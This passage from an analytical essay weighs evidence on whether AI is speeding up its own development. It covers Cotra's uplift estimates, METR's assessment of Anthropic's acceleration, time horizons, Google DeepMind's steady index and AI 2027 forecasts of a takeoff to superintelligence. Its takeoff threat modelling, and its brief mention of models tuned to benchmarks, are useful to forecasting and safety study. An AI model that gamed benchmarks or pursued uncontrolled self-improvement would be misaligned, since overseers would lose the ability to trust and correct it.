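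The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the loop could strengthen quickly. In 2023, AI couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and it has since solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research is similar to mathematics, because AI can check its results and practise thousands of times. That is a fair reason not to assume that a weak loop today will stay weak. But research on the largest models may not offer as much practice, since each attempt can take months and a lot of compute.

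### Cotra's inference from faster progress

Ajeya Cotra of METR worked in the opposite direction, inferring from the results how much AI must be helping. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as before, and that most of the current acceleration was probably due to AI. Starting from that finding, Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that researchers must have sped up by far more than a factor of two.

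Overall progress comes from training compute as well as algorithms, and compute was not growing any faster. If each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, doubling the total from two units to four would require algorithms to contribute three, so they would have to improve three times as fast. If algorithms used to contribute two-thirds of progress, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three because both the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

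Cotra also assumes that labour and experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms (ρ = 0). Without extra compute, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. This gives an uplift of 4 to 9 at the start of the acceleration.

The uplift then has to keep rising, because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Suppose algorithmic efficiency used to triple every year. In six months it would have grown 1.7-fold, but at double the pace it grows threefold, so it ends up 1.7 times higher than on the old trend. With a return to research of 1, keeping up the new pace then takes 1.7 times as much research effort as the old trend would have supplied. If labour counts for half, that means three times as much labour, so the uplift has to rise from 4 to 12.

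Cotra's estimate for today is about 10, though she calls it very uncertain. She compares it to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, which would help much more than having ten times as many colleagues. Anthropic staff now informally report a similar uplift of about 12, but this adds only a little support because staff estimates have the biases already described.

The result is sensitive to each step. At triple the old pace of algorithmic progress, the same six months would raise the necessary uplift from 9 to 81, and nobody reports an uplift that large. Either algorithmic progress has sped up by closer to two times, or the difficulty of finding new ideas is rising more slowly than this calculation assumes. For the starting figure, the overall speed-up, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending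 on how the benchmarks are analysed. If algorithms used to supply half of progress and AI caused all of the acceleration, that range implies an initial uplift of between 1.4 and 23.

A strong compute bottleneck would raise the necessary uplift further. If ρ is −0.4, the value from manufacturing, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress takes about five times the labour, and tripling it takes about 22 times. If AI has caused most of a twofold acceleration, that is some evidence against such a strong bottleneck. Outsiders can't check how much of the acceleration AI caused, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

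### Why the estimates differ

Cotra asks how much AI speeds up researchers today, while Cunningham and colleagues and Naam ask whether AI could keep accelerating progress without more people or chips. A large speedup does not imply that it could. When outside inputs produce one unit of progress, a loop with a strength of 0.5 adds half a unit, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, for a total of two units. In general, if outside inputs keep growing at their old rate, a loop of strength s below 1 raises the pace of overall progress until it settles at 1/(1 − s) times what it would be without the loop.

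The table compares the estimates in these terms, assuming a return to research of 1. The uplift rows spread the uplift over 16 ECI points.

| Basis of the estimate | Gain in research effort per ECI point | Loop strength | Eventual pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes a tenth of research spending (matches Naam's range) | 1.5–3% | 0.1–0.2 | 1.1–1.2 times |
| Fourfold uplift, labour is half of research | 4% | 0.28 | 1.4 times |
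| Tenfold uplift (Cotra), labour is half of research | 7% | 0.47 | 1.9 times |
| Fourfold uplift, counted in full (Cunningham and colleagues) | 9% | 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| Threshold | 15% | 1 | never settles |

Cotra's tenfold uplift and the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues therefore both imply a feedback loop about half as strong as self-sustaining acceleration requires. Such a loop would roughly double the pace of progress, though not immediately. If training compute grows fourfold a year and outside research inputs threefold, a loop of strength 0.5 makes progress 1.6 times as fast after one year and 1.9 times after two. Naam's range is harder to reconcile with a doubling caused mostly by AI, because a loop that weak would speed up progress by at most about a quarter. His range would be more accurate if something other than AI explained most of Anthropic's acceleration, or if other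 companies had sped up much less.

Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That would require a much stronger loop than the ones in the table, and the latest staff estimates are too rough to show whether the loop is becoming that strong. Reported uplift tripled from about 4 in March to about 12 in the autumn. If models improved by 16 ECI points a year, they gained about nine points in those seven months, and each point raised researchers' output by 12%. If labour is half of research, each point raised research effort by 6%. Both figures halve if models improved twice as fast. All of these figures are below the 15% threshold, but 12% would be well above the 7% threshold that applies if algorithmic efficiency is growing tenfold a year.

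## Has measured AI progress been steady or has it sped up?

If AI is helping researchers as much as Anthropic's staff believe, models should be improving faster than they used to. Several measures suggest they are. But progress also sped up in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have been the cause. Whether a trend looks steady also depends partly on the scale used.

### Straight lines and curves

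Progress in chess programs is linear by one measure and exponential by another. People often say that the programs improve only linearly, because their Elo ratings rise by about the same number of points each year. As Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. A gain of 400 points multiplies those odds by ten, so a program that gains 50 points a year improves its odds against a fixed opponent by 33% a year, which is exponential growth.

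The same holds for any quantity A that grows exponentially. If dA/dt = kA, then log(A) rises at the constant rate k. The ECI behaves like a logarithm of training compute, since each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points. A change of pace looks very different on the two scales. If a quantity triples every year and its logarithm then starts to rise twice as fast, the quantity grows ninefold every year.

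Whether progress appears to be speeding up or slowing down can depend on the scale used to measure it. A score that rises from 10 to 20, 32 and then 46 over three years gains more points each year, but its percentage growth falls from 100% to 60% to 44%. Without a natural unit for intelligence, nobody can say which description is right.

Some findings don't depend on the choice of scale. If A reaches infinity at a finite date (singular growth), so does its logarithm. If progress doubles its speed overnight, the speed just after the break is twice the speed just before it on any smooth scale. An abrupt change in a trend is therefore better evidence of a real speed-up than a gentle upward bend.

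Time horizons can also shoot upwards without any feedback. Ord compares them to the mean time between failures, which engineers use to measure reliability. Suppose an AI system makes 0.5 mistakes an hour, and its developers reduce that by 0.1 every year. The average time between mistakes rises from 2 hours to 2.5, 3.3, 5 and then 10. After five years it becomes infinite, because the system has stopped making mistakes. An infinite time horizon would likewise mean only that a model never failed at the kind of task METR sets, however long the task. The model might still be worse than a person at learning on the job, learning from a few examples or having original ideas.

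Some doublings of the time horizon are harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the horizon keeps doubling at the same pace beyond about 30 minutes, the underlying improvement has sped up.

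### Time horizons and the ECI

METR previously estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months, or slightly more than tripled each year. In 2026 it revised its estimates after adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* calculates from the new figures that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024.

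The change may have been more gradual than those two figures suggest. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He had thought a big increase in reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. Progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps, even though companies had by then trained several models much bigger than GPT-4.

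Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 14 hours in early 2026, or only about one hour if the model had to succeed 80% of the time. Todd estimated from other benchmarks that Mythos Preview, released two months later, would have a horizon of about 40 hours. That was longer than any task in METR's set, so METR could not measure it directly.

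METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

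The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) to allow for uncertainty about how long each task takes a person. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed much more, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time. But if METR gave its hardest tasks to its fastest people, it underestimated the length of those tasks, and true horizons have grown faster than the published ones. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

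Passing a test is also different from doing useful work. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark.

Progress on the ECI has sped up much as it has on the time horizon. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted results left out of the fitting. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. It linked the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

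The agreement between these measures is weaker evidence than it seems. All three rely heavily on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and companies train reasoning models on the same sort of task. A method that helped mainly with checkable tasks would speed up progress on all three measures without speeding up progress on other tasks.

### Faster progress without self-improvement

Reinforcement learning can explain a temporary speed-up even if AI does nothing to speed up research. Companies at first used only a small part of their training compute for it, so they could increase that part much faster than the total. Suppose, with invented figures, that reinforcement learning starts with 1% of training compute and grows twentyfold a year while the total grows fourfold. Its share would be 5% after one year and 25% after two, and before the end of the third year it would need more than the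 total. From then on it could grow only as fast as the total. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow for this reason in 2026 or 2027, but METR was still reporting rapid improvement in November 2026.

A company can also make one unusually large training run. Todd estimates that Mythos Preview brought about six months of Anthropic's usual progress in two. It cost about five times as much to use as the previous model, which suggests that it was about five times as large. If its training compute also rose fivefold, that alone would add about 10 ECI points, or eight months of progress at 15 points a year. No company can keep increasing compute fivefold every two months, so a jump of this kind brings forward progress that would otherwise have come later.

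Some apparent accelerations come from adding companies together. Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. If one company starts with 90% of revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, and another starts with 10% and grows tenfold every year, their combined growth accelerates from 4.2-fold in the first year to 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. The record for the best model can accelerate in the same way when a fast-improving company overtakes a slower one.

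Another possibility is that planning and correcting mistakes are general skills. A model that had learned them well enough for a task that takes several weeks might manage one that takes several months, so horizons would grow faster and faster. One of Todd's readers objected that junior programmers who can handle projects of a few weeks are not automatically as good as senior ones at leading projects that last years.

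Todd also considered whether AI had sped up Anthropic's own research, but thought the effect was too small. He accepted Greenblatt's estimate that AI had made the researchers about 1.6 times as productive, which would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. With only one new model to go on at the time, he reasonably thought the most likely explanations were chance, Anthropic catching up with its rivals, or a single large increase in compute.

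### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

By the autumn METR had much better evidence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a detailed summary of the assessment METR published on 5 November. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working inside Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees, studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, and saw the scores of some unreleased models.

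Their main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, reads the new trend as 29 points a year, which would make the old one about 15. If an AECI point represents the same increase in effective compute as a point on Epoch AI's ECI, effective compute used to grow tenfold a year and now grows about 85-fold.

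The confidence interval accounts for noise in the scores but not for differences between reasonable ways of analysing them. When METR varied its methods, the estimated speed-up ranged from a factor of 1.1, which is hardly any speed-up, to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that the pace of Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had probably doubled, though a factor near 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

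The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. METR gives two possible reasons. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, in which case part of the later rise is a correction. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's models look worse than they are.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos Preview, with the trend otherwise unchanged. He thinks that explanation fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. dprkay found that combining a jump at Mythos Preview with a trend 1.63 times as steep afterward fits quite well. Some, but not all, of METR's 1.9 could therefore come from a one-off gain.

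METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a twofold speed-up is 2^0.8, or about 1.7-fold. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, use the same figure and put it five months ahead of their AI 2027 scenario. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers saw "signs of life".

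Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is weaker evidence against the bottleneck view than it sounds, because a shortage of experiment compute would have little effect at this stage. In the earlier table, ten times the labour multiplies research output by 3.2 with no ceiling (ρ = 0) and by 2.8 with a firm one (ρ = −0.2). The difference becomes large only with far more labour than Anthropic has today.

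### What readers cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. Even people who saw it could interpret much of it in more than one way, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. The 80% is METR's expert opinion, and outsiders cannot recalculate it.

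Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public when METR published its findings. METR takes no payment for assessments, but it relies on companies for access.

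METR does not seem to have been looking for a dramatic result. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected much acceleration, and Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times for the release of Claude Opus 5.5.

The private version of Anthropic's August risk report also contained a figure close to METR's. According to Brinsa, METR used data in that version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Anthropic's own central estimate was slightly below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. Both figures are just below the twofold speed-up that Anthropic treats as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July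 models were low, but said those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

### Did reinforcement learning simply arrive late?

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposes a different explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. In a comment written after METR's assessment, the blogger notes that the slope of the industry's best ECI scores roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024. That speed-up came from OpenAI, which had introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. The trend looks about straight on either side of that break.

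OpenAI and Anthropic therefore each doubled their pace once, about a year apart, rather than the whole industry doubling its pace twice. Nobody credited OpenAI's speed-up to coding agents, which were too weak in 2024, so nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's should have a different cause. Anthropic may have got the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning as OpenAI, but later.

METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out, since a company can move compute into reinforcement learning without increasing the total any faster. But METR saw how much compute Anthropic used at each stage of training, so it could judge this better than outsiders. METR also accepts that causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Its 80% figure applies only to the present.

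Those two claims fit together only if the causes changed while the speed-up lasted. Amodei's February 2026 guess that AI gave a 15–20% speed-up would account for only about a quarter of a 1.9-fold speed-up on a logarithmic scale. METR judged that AI's share was about four-fifths by October. If the total speed-up stayed near 1.9-fold throughout, the other causes must have faded about as fast as AI's contribution grew. That is possible, because a one-off gain from reinforcement learning should fade and AI tools improved a great deal in those months, but it would be a convenient coincidence. Otherwise, either the total rose during the year and the scores are too noisy to show it, or METR gives AI too much credit.

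A rising total seems at least as likely as an exact handover, because a year of data from one company includes very few models. A rising total would be more welcome to METR than to anyone hoping that the trend has settled at a new steady rate.

### Google DeepMind's steady index

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had been rising at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

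A month later, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu sounded less cautious, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains in an interview covered by The News International in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). He was using the term in its broadest sense, to mean AI helping to build its successors.

Both statements can be true, because better AI tools may only be making up for ideas getting harder to find. A company can also release models more often without improving them faster. An interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, but Google DeepMind has published too little about its index for outsiders to know how quickly it would show a change.

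Data on everyday work at OpenAI and Google also look less dramatic than the benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the length of tasks that AI completes inside those companies with the length predicted from ECI scores. At an 80% success rate, the predicted length was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

A gap that large doesn't necessarily mean slower growth. If horizons double every four months, a 33-fold gap is a delay of about 20 months, and performance on real work could be improving just as fast from a lower starting point. Naam's more important finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict. But employees choose which jobs to give an AI, and they probably give it harder ones as it improves. That would hold down the success rate at any given task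 length, so the internal figures may understate how much the models have improved.

### Have discoveries sped up?

Progress can also be measured without benchmarks, by looking at what people have discovered with the help of AI. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR collected public records of discoveries in several fields and looked for changes in slope. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports that the discovery of security vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply. Mathematical results had accelerated somewhat, though they are harder to count objectively. Optimisations, such as faster algorithms, had shown no dramatic acceleration.

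Of the three, optimisation is closest to the work that improves AI, so the result gives some support to the bottleneck view. The support would be stronger if companies published everything they found. A company gains prestige by announcing a mathematical proof, but announcing a better way to train models would help its competitors. Cunningham and Rush think it quite plausible that the laboratories are making discoveries they do not disclose. The public record is therefore least complete on training methods, which matter most to the self-improvement loop.

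Their conclusion about mathematics is already out of date, because AI has since solved one of the field's most famous open problems. That would barely change a count of results, since a major proof and a minor one are counted equally.

### Different companies, measures and periods

The table sets these findings side by side.

| Measure | Whose progress | Periods compared | Change in pace |
|---|---|---|---|
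| METR time horizon | Leading public models | Before 2024 and since | About 2 times |
| ECI | Leading public models | Before and after the 2024 break | About 2 times |
| AECI | Anthropic, with internal models | March 2024 to October 2025, and since | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI analysis with other developers added | All developers | As above | 1.4 times |
| Google DeepMind's internal index | Google DeepMind | Up to October 2026 | No significant change |
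| Public optimisations | Everyone who publishes | Up to August 2026 | No dramatic change |

Most of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what each row measures. The first two rows show a speed-up that began in 2024, before AI could have contributed much to research. METR's baseline for Anthropic starts in March 2024, so it leaves out most of the slower years, but Anthropic's own scores did not speed up until late 2025. Google DeepMind's steady index and Anthropic's acceleration concern different companies. Combining the two would give an industry figure between 1 and 1.9, and METR's figure of 1.4 falls within that range.

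It is harder to explain why two companies whose AI writes most of their code have such different results. Anthropic may use its models more effectively, or have better models for this kind of work. Google DeepMind may be where Anthropic was in early 2026, with AI tools that help a lot but whose effect does not yet show in the trend. Or reinforcement learning may account for more of Anthropic's speed-up than METR believes, which would leave less of a difference to explain. The companies also use different indexes. If Google's gives more weight to tasks that need judgement, it would rise more slowly for the same improvement in coding.

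Public evidence indicates that progress on checkable tasks has sped up since 2024, and that Anthropic's has very probably sped up again since late 2025. The evidence that AI caused the second speed-up is good but not conclusive, and it is based on one company. None of these trends yet shows a growth rate that keeps rising. They look more like steady exponential growth that has switched to a faster rate. A self-improvement loop can produce this pattern whether or not it is strong enough to keep accelerating progress.

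## What evidence would tell the two pictures apart?

Steady growth at a new, faster rate is compatible with a self-improvement loop on either side of the threshold. Evidence can separate the two views only if it is more likely under one than under the other. Many of the observations people argue about are roughly as likely under either view, including the fact that AI has helped improve AI for years without causing a takeoff.

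### Does the lack of a takeoff count against one?

Commenters on an AI safety forum debated this when the examples of AI improving AI were still minor. One argued that the exponential growth seen so far should move anyone's opinion a little towards the steady-growth view, even if they still think a takeoff is more likely overall. The commenter reasoned that this record was less probable under the takeoff view, because a takeoff could already have begun, whereas exponential growth was the only outcome expected under the steady-growth view.

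Another commenter, who was about half persuaded that a takeoff would be sudden, replied that nobody who held that view had expected minor productivity gains to trigger one. The gains were therefore consistent with both views and provided almost no evidence about which was right.

Bayes' rule can show how much depends on this reply. The new odds between two theories equal the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the evidence's probability under one theory to its probability under the other. Suppose the record so far had a probability of 0.95 under the steady-growth view and 0.8 under the takeoff view. The ratio is about 1.2, so someone who started at even odds would end up 54% confident in steady growth. If the probability under the takeoff view were only 0.3, the ratio would be about 3.2 and the same person would end up at 76%.

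The figure of 0.8 suits someone who always expected people to be essential until shortly before a takeoff, while 0.3 suits someone who expected a takeoff soon after AI began to help with its own development. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on what takeoff theorists predicted in advance, and most of them made few firm predictions.

A third commenter had a better argument for the steady-growth side. If a takeoff is going to be sudden, AI should do less useful research beforehand than if change is gradual, so each new example of AI speeding up research without a takeoff is some evidence for gradual change. The commenter accepted that this evidence might be weak, but was reluctant to dismiss it when people who expected a takeoff had rarely said what would surprise them.

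The reply was that the two sides disagree about how sharply progress will speed up, not about how far it will get before then. People who expect powerful AI soon also tend to expect a sudden takeoff, so they may expect a lot of useful AI now. The person who gave this reply had once spent about an hour with Christiano and Cotra trying to find a disagreement about the next five years, and had found it difficult.

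Many gradualists also reject the steady-growth view. Christiano expected growth to become faster than exponential, but with more warning than in a sudden takeoff. If growth stayed exponential for years after AI took over nearly all of the research, he would be wrong too.

More years without a takeoff would count against only some versions of the takeoff view. If someone gives a takeoff a 10% chance every year, they imply a 59% chance of five years without one, so five such years count against their theory. Years before full automation don't count against the view that a takeoff will come only afterward. That view is reasonable, but no evidence can count against it until its supporters define full automation and say how soon the acceleration should follow.

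### How well has *AI 2027* done?

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) put dates on their predictions in *AI 2027*, which describes month by month how a fictional company, OpenBrain, might hand its research over to AI. They considered 2027 the most likely year for this, although their median dates were somewhat later.

In *AI 2027*, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster by early 2026. By January 2027, the latest version of its older model could double the pace, and its newest model triples it. Algorithmic progress accounts for only about half of AI progress in the scenario, so tripling it makes overall progress twice as fast.

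METR's estimates for Anthropic in October 2026 are for overall progress. To compare them with the scenario, the table converts them using METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

| Overall speed-up | Part due to AI | Implied speed-up of algorithms | Closest point in *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | Early 2026 |
| 1.4 times | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | Soon after early 2026 |
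| 2 times (METR's main estimate) | 1.7 times | 2.5 times | Around January 2027 |
| 3 times | 2.4 times | 3.8 times | After January 2027 |

By this conversion, METR's main estimate puts Anthropic about three months ahead of the scenario. Lifland and colleagues, several of whom co-wrote the scenario, put the lead at five months. Mowshowitz also thinks events are several months ahead, and says that a naive extrapolation leaves less than a year until AI can fully improve itself. But METR also said it would not be surprised by a speed-up of 1.3, which would put Anthropic more than six months behind.

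Other parts of the scenario have held up less well. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they raised to about 75% in July. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark, was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted.

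At 65% of the predicted pace, the takeoff that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to late 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected a somewhat later takeoff than this calculation gives, because they thought growth in compute and staff would slow.

They also found in February that AI was speeding up research less than predicted, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much it helped in early 2025. By their estimates, the research speed-up went from behind their prediction to five months ahead of it within nine months. Either AI's contribution grew very quickly or at least one of the estimates is wrong.

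Naam was much less favourable in September, concluding that the real world "looks nothing like METR or AI 2027". He argues that real AI research is harder than benchmarks or forecasts suggest. His comparison and METR's can both be right, because the pace of progress can double even if AI completes much shorter tasks at work than its benchmark scores imply. He also wrote before METR published its findings about Anthropic.

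A close match so far would be weak evidence for a takeoff anyway. The scenario's forecasts through 2026 rely heavily on "extrapolating straight lines" for compute, algorithms and benchmarks. Its authors called the later part much less certain, because that is when AI starts to speed up research enough to change those trends. The years scored so far mostly test whether progress continued as usual, which supporters of the bottleneck view also expected.

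Most forecasting records are weak evidence for telling the two pictures apart. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress. Superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) were the furthest off, while leaders of AI companies had been only a little too optimistic. These results are a good reason to distrust cautious forecasts of how capable AI will be next year. They are weaker evidence about whether growth will keep accelerating, because progress at a faster but steady rate would also have beaten those forecasts.

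### A surprise for the forecasters

The speed-up at Anthropic surprised even the forecasters whose scenario had predicted a takeoff. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) had pushed back their forecast for full automation of coding by three to five years, partly because they expected AI to speed up research less before then. In August 2026, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be making progress 1.7 times as fast by November.

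After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on its AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

That is a large change to make because of one noisy measurement. Suppose METR would report a doubling 70% of the time if AI really had sped up progress that much, and 10% of the time if it had not. Someone who initially gave the speed-up a 4% chance of being real should raise that to only about 23% after seeing the report. The forecasters also had other evidence, and they had never treated their model's output as their final opinion. But when a measurement contradicts a model this badly, measurement error may explain part of the gap.

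The new forecasts are at least specific enough to be proved wrong. Extending recent trends in different ways puts the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Rerunning the model and keeping only simulations that match METR's finding gives a median of February 2027. Cunningham and colleagues cite a more cautious forecast from August 2025, in which experts gave a 20% chance, and superforecasters an 8% chance, that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029.

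The arrival of such an AI would not prove the takeoff view right, because the test is how fast AI improves afterwards. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) makes the most useful prediction about this. It starts from a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading company can, but much faster and more cheaply. Its median forecast is that superintelligence follows about a year later without any increase in training compute, though with wide margins of error. If AI were still improving at an ordinary pace three or four years after a superhuman coder arrived, that would be serious evidence for a bottleneck.

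### Tests still to come

The two views make different predictions about several things that people could measure over the next few years.

| What to watch | Bottleneck view | Takeoff view |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress when compute growth slows | Slows within a few years | Keeps speeding up once AI does the research |
| Progress with staff and compute held fixed | Each doubling takes longer than the last | Each doubling takes less time, once AI does the research |
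| Generation time | Stops falling at weeks or months | Keeps falling, or each round achieves much more |
| Research gained per unit of AI capability | Levels off below the threshold | Rises past the threshold |
| The faster growth seen at Anthropic | Holds steady or fades | Keeps climbing |

The first two tests give little warning of a takeoff, because both pictures predict that progress will slow if compute and staff stop growing while people still do essential parts of the research. The predictions clearly differ only after AI has taken over that work. The amount of research gained per unit of capability is a more useful early sign, because it should rise before the last people leave the research process.

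When compute growth slows, algorithmic efficiency would be a better test than the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), because slower growth in training compute would hold the ECI back under either view. If research is fully automated and efficiency keeps growing faster each year while the supply of chips levels off, that would be strong evidence against the bottleneck view.

A company could test the two pictures without waiting for a chip shortage by giving an automated research group a fixed set of computers and seeing whether each doubling of efficiency came sooner than the last. The trial would have to continue past the first easy gains, because an AI might find these very quickly and then run out. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on a chip. If a kernel already runs at half of the chip's possible speed, research can at most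 double its speed. A few months of acceleration in one kind of work would therefore prove little.

**Generation time.** Companies can release models more often without shortening a round of self-improvement, which is complete only when a better AI has helped to build its successor. Two updates to the same model may belong to a single round. Doubling times don't reveal the length of a round either. Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the doubling time is the length of a round divided by the number of doublings it achieves. A laboratory whose six-month rounds each quadruple its AI's capability therefore has the same doubling time as one whose three-month rounds each double it. The first may still be able to speed up by shortening its rounds, which the second has already partly done.

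If rounds of self-improvement stopped getting shorter, that would limit one source of acceleration. A sudden takeoff would still be possible, because each round could achieve more than the last.

**Research gained per unit of capability.** Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold at a 15% gain in research effort per ECI point, and the recent average at roughly 9%. Lifland and colleagues argue that the gain per point must have been rising. If it continues to rise linearly, they expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in July or December 2027, depending on when they assume the rise began.

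The difference could become very large over the next ten points. Anthropic's staff informally report that AI multiplies their output by about 12. Suppose labour counts for half of research, so that raising research effort by 15% takes about 30% more labour. The uplift would then have to rise from 12 to about 240 to stay at the threshold over ten points. It would rise only to about 40 at the rate implied by staff reports between March and the autumn. That gap should be detectable in surveys even if staff exaggerate their uplift.

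The surveys would be much less useful if algorithmic efficiency were growing tenfold a year, as one estimate suggests. The threshold would then be about 7% per point, and an uplift of about 49 would reach it. The difference between 40 and 49 is far too small to detect by asking researchers how productive they feel.

One test is whether the faster growth at Anthropic lasts. If it fades, that would suggest a one-off gain, such as the one from reinforcement learning that *METR Time Horizons* predicted would run out. Steady growth at twice the old rate would suggest that AI's help was still increasing, because on Cotra's reasoning it would have to keep increasing just to hold the new pace.

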